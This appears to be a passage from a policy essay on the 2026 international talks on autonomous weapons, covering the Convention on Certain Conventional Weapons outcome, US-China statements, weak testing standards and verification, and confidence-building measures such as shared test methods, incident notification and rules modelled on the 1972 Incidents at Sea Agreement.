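The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

From 2024 to 2026, an expert group under a Dutch chair drafted elements of a possible agreement. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The group had earlier agreed on some practical limits. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, these included restricting a weapon's targets and operating time, training its operators, and not deploying a weapon that cannot comply with the law.

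Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to a phrase that described measures to prevent harm during a weapon's life as additional to states' legal obligations. Many states already have a legal duty to review weapons, and the organisation thought the phrase would give the measures less weight than the rest of the text.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). The November conference then had to decide what to do with it.

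Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the number depends on how support is defined. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour worldwide, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. More than 70 accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). If the parties had decided by a two-thirds vote, 86 votes would have been enough.

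Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" of unspecified status.

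*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone there seemed to understand. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

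The expert group now has until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. A Brazilian diplomat said that the countries that wanted rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

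The outcome changes little for reliability before 2028. The mandate sets no testing standard, although the instrument could include one. The mandate also concerns autonomous weapons, so the instrument would probably not cover software that recommends targets to people. Such a treaty would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where commanders approved the target themselves.

Løvold thinks that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way, without waiting for the largest military powers. But the United States, Russia and China, whose competition in AI matters most, have joined neither ban.

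### What Washington and Beijing said after their summit

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

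An unwritten promise is easy to deny later, and a breach of this one would rarely be obvious. People were involved in the decision at Minab, but they bypassed the warnings on their screens. An armed force could also keep an officer at every console while halving its testing.

The two countries had been more precise in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side is known to have wanted AI to control such decisions, so the agreement was easy to accept. But both governments put it in writing, which at least gave each a statement it could hold the other to.

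### How missing standards could lower safety

States share no measure of what counts as "tested". Two states could both truthfully announce that they have tested their autonomous drones, even if one ran 3,000 trials in all weathers and the other ran 200 on a dry range in June. An official who wants to skip the winter trials can therefore say, correctly, that the programme still meets every international commitment.

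The careful state also has no good way to prove that it has tested its systems. Publishing its results might reveal which vehicles its drones fail to recognise, and a rival might not believe them anyway. In the trust game from the section on models, both states prefer to test as long as each expects the other to. If neither can convince the other that it will test, either may skip testing, even though both would prefer that neither did.

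A careless state faces almost no consequences until something goes wrong, while the rewards for speed come sooner. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that acting at the speed of AI brings more advantage than the slow development of international norms, so militaries that compete on speed tend to give less weight to agreeing with others. Annett proposes building legal and ethical limits into software and command procedures instead of adding them through outside reviews. This could make restraint faster, but it would also make it even harder for outsiders to see.

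All of this is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened. An American order cut the Pentagon's testing office, citing cost and duplication, and a treaty might not have prevented that. Nobody has shown that states that endorsed the Political Declaration do more testing than other states.

### The case against new rules

Russia holds that existing law is sufficient. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate said the solution to problems with conventional weapons lay "purely" in full compliance with that law, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). The delegate also accused some governments and campaigners of inventing humanitarian concerns to justify bans.

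Russia's motives for arguing that existing law is sufficient may be doubtful, but the argument has legal merit. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. A commander who releases a drone without knowing what it will hit may already be breaking those laws. A government that ignores the existing rule may also ignore a new one.

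The United States is more concerned with what a treaty would prevent. It pointed out in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, that the technology can also help armed forces comply with the law. For example, a missile could recognise an ambulance and turn away. A broad ban could remove such a weapon along with the dangerous ones. The United States (2025) has also called the expert group the best forum, and it promotes a competing set of "Draft Articles" that Czechia and ten other states had endorsed by October 2025.

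The objection that I would expect to trouble a defence minister most is that strict rules bind only those who obey them.

Several European countries have left the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat, as Al-Monitor notes. Russia had never joined, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that Russia still had. An armed force that must run 3,000 trials before fielding a drone could be in the same position if its enemy has to run only 200.

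The comparison with mines is limited because a country that gives up mines loses their protection, while testing a drone usually gives its soldiers a better one. A government therefore has reason to do much of that testing even if its rival does none. The objection is strongest in a war, when a delay immediately leads to deaths, and for rules that ban a useful weapon outright.

Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons but does not specify how often a target-recognition system may mistake a bus for a tank, or how many trials are needed to show that such mistakes are rare. Neither government's argument addresses this gap. According to Jurist, most governments at the conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. A technical annex on testing could help fill the gap without banning anything, though states would still have to trust each other to follow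 it.

### What a rival could check

Inspectors have verified nuclear agreements by measuring physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart without opening them by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently.

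Inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, explain that researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even with a complete copy of a rival's targeting software, an inspector could not read its failure rate from the code and would have to test it. Few armed forces would hand over such a copy.

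Software is also easy to hide and to change. Developers can email it or publish it openly, as Swissinfo points out, so there may be no factory for a satellite to photograph. A drone's software can be changed the day after the drone passes an inspection.

Cryptography might help inspectors check that deployed drones run the software that was tested. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file produces a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. A state could give its rival the hash of the software version it had tested. Inspectors could later pick drones at random, calculate the hash of the software aboard, and compare the two. If one drone in ten carried an untested version, checking 29 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

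But inspectors would need equipment they trusted inside a rival's weapon, and the owner could change the software after they left. Inspectors also couldn't judge the quality of the tests from a matching hash. The method is better suited to allies who share weapons than to the United States and China.

Imperfect checks could still be useful. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival tests properly. A promise from the rival would not change that estimate, because a careless rival would make the same promise. But suppose there is also an inspection that catches 40 percent of careless states and never accuses a careful one. Of 100 such rivals, all 40 careful ones would pass, along with 36 of the 60 careless ones. The chance that a rival that passes is careful is therefore 40 in 76, or about 53 percent. In the trust game, testing becomes the better choice above 50 percent,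 so a passed inspection would be enough to make testing the state's better choice.

The figures are invented, and no inspection of this kind exists. Such an inspection would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. But the example shows that an agreement can be worth having even if most cheating goes undetected.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for agreed limits on AI, partly because private companies lead its development and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limiting what each side may have. Most of the remedies below are of this type.

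### Shared test methods and published policies

States could agree on how to test military AI even if they disagree about which systems to build. A common method might require them to state the conditions of each trial, count repeated frames from one video as one trial, and restart the count after a major update to the system. Calling a system "tested" would then mean roughly the same thing in different countries.

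Rivals could read a shared test method but could not check whether a state had followed it. Publishing the method would reveal few secrets, much as the American speech about code locks in 1962 described the idea without giving the design. The test data are more sensitive, because an enemy could learn how to disguise its own vehicles from images of those a recogniser fails to identify. States would therefore have to apply the shared method to private data. A single public set of images would avoid this secrecy, but developers would soon fit their software to it.

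Shared test methods are probably the easiest remedy to begin with, because a state that wants reliable weapons can use them even if a rival cheats. Allies can also demand the results before a joint operation. The White House ordered American officials to write standard test methods for national security AI by October 2026, so publishing the less sensitive parts would take little extra work. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, partial safety improvements sometimes encourage states to field riskier systems, and shared methods could have the same effect.

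Publishing testing policies is a more modest step. The A Coruña declaration encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. A rival could check that a policy exists and perhaps track the budget and staff of the office that applies it, but it could not see the waivers, which might matter more than the policy. The United States could publish the yearly number of reviews and waivers under its directive on autonomous weapons without naming any weapon.

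Openness about cuts to testing could give a rival a reason to hurry too. China's analysts can read that the Pentagon halved the staff of its testing office, whereas a similar Chinese cut might never become public. But secrecy can also alarm a rival, and the American cut would probably have become known through Congress anyway.

### Notice of incidents

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. Pakistan tracked it but could not tell from the radar whether the launch was a mistake, and India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. No AI was involved, but a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could leave two nuclear-armed rivals with the same uncertainty and less time to resolve it.

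In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An equivalent for AI could be a message that a drone has crossed a border because of a fault and that no attack is under way. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

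Because the rival could see only the drone and not the fault, a government could use the channel to excuse a deliberate attack, though the excuse would become less convincing each time. Explaining what caused the fault would also help an enemy reproduce it. A useful first message would therefore include what happened and how the other side can safely stop the weapon, leaving the technical explanation for later or for the owner's engineers.

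A crisis communication channel is also no use if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Using a channel regularly for small incidents might make officials more likely to answer in a crisis.

Notifying the other side of incidents limits the damage from a failure but does not directly improve testing. Over several years, it might give each side a rough idea of how often the other's systems fail. It could also make American or Chinese officers less candid in reports to their own headquarters, if they fear the other government will see them.

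### Limits on particular uses

States can also agree not to use AI for certain tasks, however well it has been tested. The usual proposal is to keep nuclear launch under human control. Others would ban autonomous attacks on people, or autonomous weapons in areas where rival forces often meet.

The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, is an encouraging precedent. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows those that soldiers use to measure distance or guide bombs. The United States, Russia and China all joined. Few armies considered the banned weapon essential, and doctors would probably notice if many soldiers had the same eye injuries.

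A limit on autonomy would be hard to verify from physical evidence, because two drones can look and fly the same even if an operator approves the attacks of only one. Investigators who recovered a drone's wreckage might learn that it could attack on its own, but not whether it had. Limits on where a weapon operates or what equipment it carries are easier to check. A satellite can show whether an autonomous submarine is in a prohibited area, and an inspector could see whether a vehicle has a particular sensor or launcher. These limits address only part of the problem, since a permitted drone with bad software can still hit a school.

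No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch system, but a promise to keep people in control of it is still fairly credible, because each government has strong reasons to fear an accidental launch by its own computers. A promise to keep an operator in control of every attack drone is less credible in a war with heavy jamming, because jamming can cut the operator's link to the drone, and a side that keeps its promise may then be unable to use its drones.

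### The Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires captains to keep clear of each other, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires advance notice of exercises that endanger shipping. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

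The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or give inspectors access to any ship. A captain who saw a violation could photograph it and send the evidence to the annual meeting. If the other navy kept breaking the rules, his own could break them too. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

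Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement might require an uncrewed vessel to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships and show a light when it is operating without human control. A rival could check the distance with radar but would have to trust the light, because it could not see the vessel's software.

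A rule about how autonomous systems behave could improve testing without anyone inspecting the tests. Suppose it sets a minimum distance between vessels, and a navy's autonomous vessels come too close to a rival's once in every 200 encounters. With 1,000 encounters a year, the rival can expect to film about five violations. To avoid the embarrassment, the navy would have to find the fault and test the repair. Such a rule would penalise carelessness before anyone died, which none of the existing declarations does.

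A rival could sail close to an autonomous vessel in different ways to learn how it reacts, or to provoke it into breaking the rules and then complain. Marking a vessel as uncrewed may make it a more tempting target, because attacking it kills nobody. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea near the Philippines and returned it five days later.

The 1972 agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid accidents. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China wants American patrols to stay away from its coast, so it may regard some danger as useful. Rules for autonomous vessels would probably work better on the open ocean, where neither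 navy gains from a collision, than in the waters around Taiwan.
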